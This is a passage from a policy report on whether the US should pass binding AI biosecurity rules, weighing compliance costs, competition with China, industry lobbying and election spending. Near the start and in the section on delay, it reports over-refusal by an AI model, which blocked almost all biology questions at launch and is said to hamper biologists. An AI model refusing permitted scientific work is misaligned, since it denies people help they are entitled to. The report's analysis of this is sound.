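Opponents of new rules mostly dispute how much AI multiplies the risk. Many also doubt that a rule would remove much of the risk, since an attacker could use a foreign open-weight model. Some think rules would do far more harm than the expense of compliance suggests, because safeguards also block honest scientists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then cut the blocks by about 85 percent in August to reduce false alarms. The model still refuses dual-use work in fields such as virology.

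Supporters of a binding law dispute that a multiplier measured in 2025 still holds. They can answer objections about the law's burden by pointing out that requiring a company to test a model does not require it to block every biology question.

A larger laboratory trial with current models would improve the evidence most. If 6.6 percent of the internet group succeeded again, a standard calculation suggests that researchers would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Those groups would be more than three times the size of the 2025 groups, but the trial would still cost little compared with the losses under discussion. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models, but an independent trial would persuade more people than one a developer runs on its own product.

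If novices using current models succeeded two or three times as often as the internet group, opponents would have the proof of marginal risk they ask for. Their objection to mandatory testing would be much weaker, though they could still question whether a rule would work. If a trial of that size again found no difference, supporters should stop claiming that chatbots already make novices dangerous. They could still reasonably ask for tests of new models, since the result would apply only to the models in the trial.

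Neither result would settle whether AI helps experts. To find out, researchers would need to give trained biologists a difficult but harmless laboratory project and compare those who have AI with those who don't. It would also help to repeat the trial with the public versions of the models, which include safeguards. If the models helped substantially without safeguards but not at all with them, voluntary safeguards would look effective, and the remaining case for a law would concern developers that do not use them.

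## What binding rules would cost in innovation and in competition with China

A rule that costs $50 million a year may be worth having even if AI adds only a little to the risk of an attack. Opponents think the cost would be much higher, because rules could discourage useful research and could let China overtake the United States. These two concerns require different evidence, though politicians often combine them. A rule could hold back American research without helping China, for example if Chinese developers slowed just as much.

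### A size threshold in French labor law

French companies take on many new legal duties when they reach 50 employees. They must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses this threshold to measure that impact. A company with 48 employees has a reason not to develop a new product, because the extra staff needed if it succeeded would bring the company under the rules.

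The share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Companies of different sizes may differ in other ways, so the economists also tracked how the same companies responded when demand grew in their export markets. Rising demand normally led companies to innovate more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

From these patterns, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent. That would cut annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The rules discouraged only incremental inventions, perhaps because a company wants an invention big enough to justify crossing the threshold. However, an earlier study of multinational companies found that strict labor law reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation.

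The $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act could in theory have a similar effect. A company earning $480 million might hold back its growth to avoid the rules, but it would lose far more in sales than it saved in compliance costs. Few AI developers are near the threshold, whereas France has a visible cluster of companies just below 50 employees.

The computing threshold is easier to avoid. A developer might stay below it by training a model with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This would do little damage to innovation but would leave a capable model outside the rules.

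### Investment and apps after Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people rights over their personal data and lets regulators fine a company up to 4 percent of its global revenue. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) studied the law's effect on investment in new technology companies by comparing the number of venture deals each month in the EU and the United States between January 2014 and April 2019.

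EU venture deals fell by 26.1 percent relative to American ones after the GDPR took effect, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The drop was about 30 percent for companies less than three years old. EU deals fell by a similar amount relative to the rest of the world, which suggests that investors moving money from Europe to America did not inflate the figure. The study covered less than a year after the law took effect, and the decline was steepest in the first six months. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) reports that American investors also became less likely to lead a European deal or to fund one alone.

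*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect in data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store. It attributes to the law the exit of about a third of available apps and a 47.2 percent fall in the rate at which new ones appeared. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much as the total, so the losses were not limited to bad ideas. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that deters many developers will also prevent some apps that would have succeeded.

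Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the estimate of lost apps is probably too high, because the study has no control group and other changes in the Play Store might explain the exits better. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that unaffected apps are hard to find for comparison, since the GDPR applies to anyone who handles EU residents' data. In their survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers confirm that the law had some effect, but they don't establish how large it was, partly because developers who had left the market did not take part.

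Most of this evidence does not apply to a law on a few very large AI developers. The GDPR covers even the smallest startups and restricts the personal data that many of them depend on for revenue. A law like SB 53 exempts nearly all startups and does not limit what a developer can sell. However, INFORMS reports that investors may have held back under the GDPR because they did not know what regulators would accept as compliance, and a ban on "unreasonable" risk would create the same doubt. The evidence also gives Congress a reason to be careful with biological design tools, because many small groups make them and their value is as hard to predict as an app's.

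### What the select agent rules did to research

The closest precedent in biology is the select agent program, which Congress tightened after the 2001 anthrax attacks. Dias and colleagues (2010) counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola, which the rules cover, and compared them with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium they do not cover. They then divided the number of papers by federal research funding. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) reports the results used to derive the last column of the table.

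| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper after 2002, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times as high |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times as high |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times as high |

Dias and colleagues concluded that select agent research had become two to five times as expensive. But research on *Klebsiella*, which is not a select agent, also became more expensive, so the rules cannot explain the whole increase. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* increase leaves anthrax research about 3.7 times as expensive and Ebola research about 1.5 times as expensive.

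Even these lower figures probably reflect other causes as well. Morse, a CDC scientist who co-chaired the committee that designed the original regulations, points out that the study did not account for the kind of research being funded. Animal experiments in high-security laboratories cost far more than work in a dish. Funding also rose steeply after 2001, and a field that suddenly receives much more money may produce fewer papers per dollar for a while.

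Interviews with scientists suggest that the rules caused part of the increase. Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the analysis, said everyone she spoke to complained about paperwork, according to Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Laboratories spent research money on guards, cameras and walls. In 1998, Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, waited about a month for access to a top-security laboratory. By the time of the study, new staff waited six to nine months to enter even the next level down, although the Army's own rules were stricter than the federal ones.

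Scientists still published more papers on both organisms than before, and more institutions took part. New researchers entered the field, though many soon left. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that these agents should be regulated.

Select agent rules create daily work for scientists, who must document samples, vet staff and guard rooms. A duty to test a frontier model falls on the developer, usually once per release, and creates no paperwork for biologists who use the model. The anthrax figures are therefore a poor guide to the cost of a law on frontier models, but a much better one to the cost of restricting pathogen data, since university scientists would have to apply for access and account for how they used the data. Such controls could make the affected research several times as expensive, which is a strong reason to keep the list of restricted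 data short.

### Compliance estimates and developers' budgets

Several organizations, often with a position on the rules, have estimated what AI rules would cost developers. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used leading language models to estimate from the text of the RAISE Act how long a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart, who wrote the article for AEI and criticizes the act, takes the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the law could be.

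At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $562,000, or about 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. If the language models had underestimated the work tenfold, the cost would still be only about 1 percent. The estimates were also based on an earlier version of the act, which included outside audits and a ban on unreasonably risky models, so the final law should take less work.

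SB 53 has nearly the same scope and publication duties, so its cost to a developer is probably similar. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis lists costs to the state, such as enforcing the whistleblower provisions, which are separate from developers' costs. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier draft, reports an expert estimate that a training run large enough to be covered would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. At $80 million, one run would cost more than 140 times Rinehart's highest figure.

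The Commerce Department estimated that a reporting rule it proposed under President Biden would take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. According to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), three trade groups told the department that this was far too low, and one technology executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Rinehart warns that such official estimates are often guesswork. Government auditors once found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

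European estimates seem to conflict even more. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a 2021 estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of an AI system's total cost. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) found that compliance would add between 0.07 and 1.34 percent to the investment in a general-purpose model. The Future Society used the European Parliament's draft, the strictest under discussion, and assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months, paid at San Francisco salaries. It wanted strict rules for these models, so it had a reason to show that compliance would be cheap.

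Much of the conflict comes from differences in project size. The Future Society cites a cost of about €330,000 for a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to check its own compliance. That would be roughly 17 percent of a €2 million project but less than 0.02 percent of a €2 billion one, which is about what The Future Society expected a company to invest to build a model using 10²⁶ operations. For a university laboratory with a €1 million grant, the same system would take a third of the grant.

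*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that the EU's code of practice for developers of advanced models gives no cost figure and says only that the work "merits significant investment of time and resources". The paper also cites a German government estimate for AI systems in high-risk uses, a category separate from frontier models.

| Who made the estimate | Rule | Cost to a developer | Main weakness |
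|---|---|---|---|
| Rinehart, AEI | RAISE Act, June 2025 version | 1,070 to 2,810 hours, then 280 to 1,600 a year | Language models produced the figures |
| US Commerce Department | Proposed federal reporting rule | About 333 hours a year | Trade groups called it far too low |
| The Future Society | Draft EU rules for general-purpose models | About €1.4 million for a model with 10²⁶ operations | The draft later changed |
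| German Federal Statistical Office | EU rules for high-risk systems | About $600,000, then $100,000 a year | Covers a different kind of system |

The methods behind the figures in the table are weak, but every figure is small for a frontier developer. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research and development could pay any of these amounts several times over with less than 1 percent of that budget.

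### The cost of waiting

These estimates count staff time, documents and testing, but not what a company loses if a rule delays its product. Warner's bill would have given a federal board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. If a model earned $100 million a month, a 45-day delay would postpone $150 million in revenue, more than 250 times Rinehart's highest figure.

A review could avoid such a delay if the board worked while developers ran their own tests, which already take weeks before each release. The delay would be much longer if the board were short of staff or could start only after the company had finished. The number of qualified testers the government employs may therefore matter more to companies than the amount of paperwork they must file.

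If the government could block a model's release, a company could lose all the money it spent on training the model. The government would presumably use this power only after finding a serious danger, when the rule is meant to keep the model off the market. The power would do more harm if officials used it wrongly, or if investors feared that they might. The estimates in the table don't include the effect of that fear.

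Biologists could also lose time if a law led developers to make their models refuse more questions. A company that faced penalties for harm might be slower to relax a strict filter than Anthropic was with Fable 5. A duty to test and report would give the company less reason to keep a strict filter than liability for what users do.

### The race argument, step by step

Cruz and Johnson have both cited competition with China in opposing AI bills. The full argument is that binding rules would slow American developers but not Chinese ones, that China would therefore take the lead, and that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous because China is less careful. The conclusion depends on all three claims, and any of them could be wrong.

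Some rules would slow American developers much more than others. A few thousand hours of paperwork would make no noticeable difference to a company with thousands of employees. Sanders and Casar propose a pause in advanced development, which would slow developers by design. Competition with China is therefore a much stronger argument against a pause than against SB 53, although politicians use it against both.

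Rules on release fall between these extremes, and their effect depends on whether delays accumulate. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. For example, the gap might be six months, and a government review might delay each American release by six weeks. If the company keeps working on its next model during the review, each release comes six weeks late and the public gap shrinks once, to four and a half months. If the company cannot start its next model until the review ends, the delays accumulate, and four releases eliminate the lead.

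A law can avoid that outcome by regulating release but not research. SB 1047 would also have restricted a company's internal use of an unreasonably risky model. That restriction matters more now that AI does a growing share of the leading laboratories' own research.

### China's own rules

China already regulates its AI developers. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow the government's Interim Measures for such services. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. U.S. federal law has no equivalent.

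However, the measures are mainly a tool of political control and require content to reflect "core socialist values". They do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. A national AI safety framework, first published in 2024, lists assistance with biological weapons as a risk, but companies have no legal duty to follow it. Chinese rules therefore slow some product launches without necessarily reducing the biological risks of the models.

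China regulates laboratory work more strictly. Under its Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, only organizations legally established in China may carry out medium- or high-risk biotechnology research, and they must first get approval or notify the authorities. Individuals may not buy or possess equipment or biological agents on a control list. The American select agent program focuses on listed pathogens and toxins, so on paper the Chinese law covers more kinds of work. It is much harder for outsiders to judge how strictly officials enforce it.

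China has no national policy on screening DNA orders, according to Mehta and Hopkins. Two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, take part in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and attest that they screen. They do so by choice, as do American suppliers that sell only to private customers.

China has binding rules for public chatbots and risky biotechnology, while the United States has an active public debate, independent evaluators and state transparency laws, so it is too simple to call China the less careful country. Secrecy is a better reason than carelessness to fear a Chinese lead. If a Chinese company found that its model could help design a pathogen, the American public might never find out, and American officials could not compel the company to answer.

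### Chinese models inside American companies

Being ahead matters less in biosecurity than in military or commercial competition. A terrorist needs a model that is good enough and easy to get, not the best one. If a Chinese open-weight model becomes dangerously capable some months after an American one, anyone can download it, whatever Congress has required of American companies.

This weakens the case for rules on models, because such rules would delay the danger without removing it. But it does not support the claim that rules would give China the lead, since the Chinese model would appear with or without them. A few months' delay could still be valuable if the government used the time to extend DNA screening to private sales, because screening would work against designs from any country's models.

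American companies already use many Chinese models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that startups and large companies were adopting them because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs call this adoption a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

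These companies chose Chinese models when no federal statute imposed safety duties on American developers, so regulation cannot be the main reason. Price and openness explain the choice better. The report still points to the most convincing version of the race argument. If a law made American companies less willing to publish open-weight models, more of their customers would switch to Chinese ones, which no American agency can test before release. A duty limited to testing before release would reduce that risk.

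### Whether China might slow down too

The race argument also depends on the assumption that the two governments cannot agree on limits. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. After a summit in September, the United States had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios.

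None of this obliges a Chinese company to test a model for biological risks, and it would be a mistake to write an American law on the assumption that China will follow. But the talks do weaken the claim that China would never accept limits. Both countries would suffer in a pandemic, whichever had the better models, so biological misuse is one of the easier subjects for finding a common interest.

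Mehta and Hopkins note that mistrust can stop countries from warning each other about suspicious DNA buyers, who may try one supplier after another. They mention the discovery of an illegal laboratory run by Chinese nationals near Las Vegas, which led to calls for tighter controls on Chinese suppliers.

### Rivalry as an argument for rules

Competition with China can also be a reason to support binding rules. Cotton, one of the Senate's most prominent critics of China, is the lead sponsor of S. 3741, which would require DNA suppliers to screen. AEI's Anemone Franz argues that such a mandate would protect American companies that already screen, because Chinese suppliers would have to bear the same cost or lose their American customers.

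Mehta and Hopkins add that nearly all the companies that sell screening services are American, so a mandate would increase demand for them. They compare this with drug testing, where strict federal standards gave American testing companies an early advantage that they later used abroad. The comparison is plausible, but it is a forecast, and screening could also become a cheap commodity that any country can supply, especially since free software already exists.

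The House chairs likewise want more regulation because of China. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want the country to build up American open models. Rivalry with China is therefore a reason to oppose rules that only American companies have to follow, but it favors binding rules that also apply to foreign companies selling in the United States.

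This reasoning applies well to DNA suppliers because they ship a physical product, which officials can stop at the border. A rule on models could bind a Chinese company that sells access to American customers, but not one that publishes its model's weights for anyone to copy.

### Measured, inferred and asserted costs

Researchers have measured some costs of regulation, but mostly in other fields. The French threshold study has the strongest design, and the study of venture deals has a reasonable comparison group. The figures on apps and select agents show large changes after new rules, but they are less reliable evidence of how much of the change the rules caused. All four give more reason to worry about costs to small companies and university laboratories than to frontier developers.

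Estimates of what compliance would cost a frontier developer are inferred from assumed hours and salaries. Opponents and supporters both put it far below 1 percent of a large developer's spending, and their agreement makes that conclusion more credible than any single figure. The cost of delay is also inferred, but it is much less certain because it depends on how quickly a reviewer would work.

The claim that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead over China is so far unsupported. Those who make it in Congress have not said how many months a given bill would delay American developers, or how that delay compares with the current lead. They could start by studying state laws such as SB 53. It has been in force for almost a year, so an economist could check whether covered developers now take longer to release their models, and whether Chinese developers have gained on them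 as a result.

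## How far industry money and public opinion explain the outcome

If a law like SB 53 would cost a frontier developer less than 1 percent of its spending, compliance costs alone do not explain why Congress has passed nothing. Another common explanation is the industry's political money, and AI companies do spend heavily on politics. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI complained that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability" in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an article from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. But some of the money comes from people who want regulation, and Congress has also failed to pass bills that the industry supports.

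### Federal lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter how much they spent and which subjects they raised.

| Company | 2025 | April to June 2026 | Some subjects disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $6.0 million | Online child safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.1 or $16.6 million | $5.3 million | Online child safety, copyright, chips, job training |
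| Microsoft | $10.1 million | $3.0 million | AI in education, tax, digital trade, patents |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.3 million | Export controls |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $2.0 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, health care |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy |

Alphabet has two figures for 2025 because it files through several subsidiaries (Fortune, 2026) and not every count includes the same ones. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) gives Bloomberg's lower count, and Raw Story reports the higher one from Issue One, a nonprofit that works on money in politics. The totals for Nvidia and OpenAI combine first-half figures from Issue One (2025) with second-half figures from Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The 2026 amounts come from Issue One (2026). The subjects come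 from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

Meta spent more than eight times as much on lobbying as either Anthropic or OpenAI in 2025, but the AI companies are increasing their budgets quickly. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). According to POGO, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier.

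These reports do not show how much a company spent fighting AI safety bills, because companies do not have to divide their totals by subject. Meta's total includes lobbying on child safety and privacy, which were political problems for the company long before chatbots. Anthropic's includes lobbying on AI safety standards, and the company favors binding ones, so some of the increase probably paid for lobbying in favor of regulation.

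Industry-wide totals have the same problem. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbying firms received almost $130 million in 2025 from clients whose filings mentioned AI. Those clients included the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect its members' copyrights from AI companies. The total also understates spending because it leaves out companies' own lobbyists, public relations and strategic advice.

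### Three sources of election money

Besides lobbying legislators, industry can try to influence who gets elected by funding super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest network on the industry's side, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million in 50 races, according to federal filings cited in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The network itself announced a total of more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but that figure includes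 affiliated groups, one of which does not have to disclose its donors.

Meta has aimed its own political committees mainly at the states. It put $45 million into one to fight state AI bills and then $65 million into two others, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). By June 2026 its committees had spent only $1.9 million and two were dormant, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Meta's large budget is therefore weak evidence about why bills stalled in Congress.

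Public First, founded to oppose Leading the Future, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm (Gage 2026, *The AI Factions*). The company barred its money from being spent on elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Citation Needed's *Networks* mentions critics who suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would help its business, but even if they are right, this money supports regulation.

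### The race against Alex Bores

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. They spent a combined $21.3 million for and against Bores, according to Sledge. That is almost twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together reported for federal lobbying from January 2025 through June 2026. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports a slightly higher total, with $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First in support.

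Bores, who supported regulation, lost in June, but his defeat was not a clear victory for the industry's money. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, and Public First spent more than Leading the Future, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

Leading the Future opposed only some AI rules. It supported the RAISE Act after Governor Hochul had weakened it, but opposed Bores largely because he had pushed the stronger version, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Its campaign against him may have warned other state legislators that the group would accept a disclosure law but not a ban on unreasonably risky models.

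### Why the totals differ

Published totals for election spending differ by more than $200 million. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) also counts spending by cryptocurrency companies. The headline figure in Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) is money raised, much of which the groups had not spent.

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
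| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI groups together | White |
| $237 million | Money raised by 17 committees as of 12 June | Tech Oversight |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs of all views on 68 House and Senate seats | Sataua |
| $72.3 million | Spending recorded by 6 November: $27.9 million for light regulation, $44.4 million for stronger rules | Gage |
| $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in primaries only | Sledge |
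| $37.6 million | Spending by Leading the Future alone | Citation Needed |

Gage's total of $27.9 million for all supporters of light regulation is almost $10 million less than Citation Needed's total for Leading the Future alone. Missing entries may explain part of the gap, since Gage notes that the tracker behind the $27.9 million figure had recorded only $3.2 million of spending in one Senate race, while press reports gave $4.8 million. If Gage's split between the two sides is roughly right, supporters of stronger rules outspent their opponents in the election, contrary to Steinhauser's claim.

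### The November results and misleading win rates

Most of the Republicans that AI super PACs supported in close races lost in November, whichever network had backed them. Leading the Future's biggest bet was Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The network's candidates in close House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost, but Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat it backed, won by five points.

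According to Gage, the Democrats Public First backed won and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Two smaller groups that want to make AI money a political liability opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost. But nearly all of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so many would probably have lost without any AI money in their races.

A win rate can also mislead when a group supports candidates who are sure to win. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, according to CNBC. The results of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network it is modeled on, show why such a record proves little. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). They therefore won 84 of 92 races, or 91 percent.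 If coin tosses had decided the competitive races, the expected total would have been 83 wins, or 90 percent.

A group that backs a safe candidate may still gain goodwill, and the member might take its calls. But the candidate's win does not show that the group can decide who gets elected to Congress.

### Money that nobody spends

A super PAC may influence legislators without spending anything in their races. Sledge describes Fairshake's method as building up a huge fund and using it to punish some opponents and reward allies in both parties. Other members could then imagine the same happening to them. If a senator quietly dropped a bill for this reason, the spending records would not show it.

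Leading the Future had the money to back such a threat. It held $31.5 million in reserve at mid-year, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Its leaders told NOTUS that candidates "who grasp the stakes" could expect its help.

Little that happened after June suggests the threat worked. By September, Cruz was negotiating a duty of care and Warner was asking the Senate to pass a stricter bill. Legislators now have less to fear, because Andrews used the industry's money as an argument against her opponent. According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

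The timing also limits how much super PACs can explain. The Romney–Reed bill died in January 2025, seven months before the super PAC Leading the Future existed. The threat of super PAC spending could have hurt later bills, but showing this would require evidence that members changed their positions because of it. A match between donations and votes would not be enough, because groups usually support candidates who already agree with them.

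### Companies on different sides

Industry influence is hard to measure partly because the companies disagree, and a company that supports one rule may oppose the next.

| Measure | Supporters in the industry | Opponents, or those who wanted changes |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California's vetoed bill | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| RAISE Act | Leading the Future, for the final version | Leading the Future, for the earlier version |
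| Federal override of state AI laws | Leading the Future | Public First, unless the federal law is comprehensive |
| Power to block a model, in the stalled Senate talks | None publicly | Anthropic, which reportedly objected to the injunction power |
| Mandatory DNA screening | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI; several DNA makers | No major AI company publicly |

A company and its executives can also support different policies. Brockman helped pay for Leading the Future's campaign for light regulation, while OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national requirements.

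In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed three bills: the Scale Biology Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Web of Biological Data Act (NDTV, *OpenAI Backs Bills In US Congress On AI, Biological Weapon Threats*, 2026). Judging by their titles, the bills would mainly organize, standardize and expand biological data, which would help companies that train models on it. Common standards could improve safety if they included rules on who may use the most sensitive pathogen data. But a standard for formatting data would not require OpenAI to test a model or withhold a dangerous one, so the endorsements are weak evidence that the company would accept binding biosecurity duties. Its support for mandatory national requirements and DNA screening is better evidence.

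### Public concern without a clear demand

Polls show broad concern about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75 percent had fears about AI's growth.

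Members of Congress can ignore a widely shared opinion if it changes how few people vote. Suppose 200,000 people vote in a district and 70 percent of them want AI safety rules. If one in a hundred of those supporters would switch candidates over the issue, a member who does nothing risks losing 1,400 votes. A member who won by 20,000 votes has little reason to worry about that.

The November exit polls give mixed evidence on whether AI is a low priority for voters. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. However, voters could name several factors, and more of them named government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. In NBC's exit polls, voters cared most about the economy (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had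 edge on almost all issues*).

The question also combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose for local reasons such as electricity bills. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Gage, but they had no similar vote on whether companies should test models for biological risks. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want Sanders's ban on superintelligence, Hawley's mandatory tests or only a lower electricity bill. A legislator can therefore meet some of these demands without addressing biosecurity.

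### Other explanations for the failures

Most bills fail whether or not an industry opposes them. Members had introduced at least 99 AI bills in this Congress by October, according to POGO. A plausible passage rate for bills in general is 2 percent, and at that rate about two of the 99 would become law.

Party politics also matters, although members of Congress do not divide neatly by party on AI. *Newsweek* rated them from one (AI skeptic) to five (booster) and found a wide gap on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, but much more mixed results on AI as a whole. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Leaders who hold that view can block stricter bills without pressure from donors.

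In the Senate talks, members who wanted a law could not agree on who should test models or who should be able to stop a release. Industry influenced that debate, most visibly through Anthropic's reported objections. Anthropic used its arguments and its access to the negotiators, and no one has shown that it also used campaign spending.

Industry money's most plausible effect was to make Republican leaders comfortable with waiting. Technology executives had lunch with Trump and Johnson on the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, and Johnson praised the executives' principles. It is hard to separate the executives' influence from what Trump and Johnson already believed.

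### DNA screening as a test

Congress has also failed to pass bills that industry wants, which suggests that industry opposition is not the main obstacle. The Future of AI Innovation Act failed in December 2024 despite backing from industry and members of both parties. The Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium on state AI laws, one of the industry's most valuable goals.

DNA screening is the best test of how far industry opposition explains the outcome, because it would reduce biological risk directly and few organized groups oppose it. AI executives and some of the largest DNA makers support a mandate, yet S. 3741 has not had a floor vote. A biosecurity bill can therefore fail without opposition from AI companies, because crowded calendars, split jurisdiction and a lack of urgency can be enough to stop it.

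The test does not rule out industry influence over bills on AI models. Opponents have many chances to stop a bill in Congress, so money may be much more effective at blocking bills than at passing them. A company that fails to win preemption might still help keep a testing requirement from reaching the floor.

It also matters how hard companies work for the bills they support, since signing a letter takes little effort. Axios does not mention DNA screening among the subjects it selected from OpenAI's and Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying reports, though its lists are incomplete. If the companies' lobbyists asked for a markup of S. 3741 early in the next Congress and the bill still did not advance, the case against money as the main explanation would be stronger.

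## Whether legislation can keep pace with the technology

Even if the next Congress passes S. 3741 or an AI safety bill, the law could come too late, or it could soon go out of date. These problems need different remedies, though critics who say that law cannot keep up with AI often treat them as one. Congress can act earlier by legislating on what it knows now. But the more detail it puts into the statute, the sooner the wording may stop fitting the technology. American legislators have faced both problems before, with genetic engineering, dangerous pathogens, smallpox and chemical plants.

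### Recombinant DNA and the bills of 1977

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium might acquire genes that caused cancer or made it resistant to antibiotics. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments. About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide how to resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the risk of each experiment and to rule out a few experiments.

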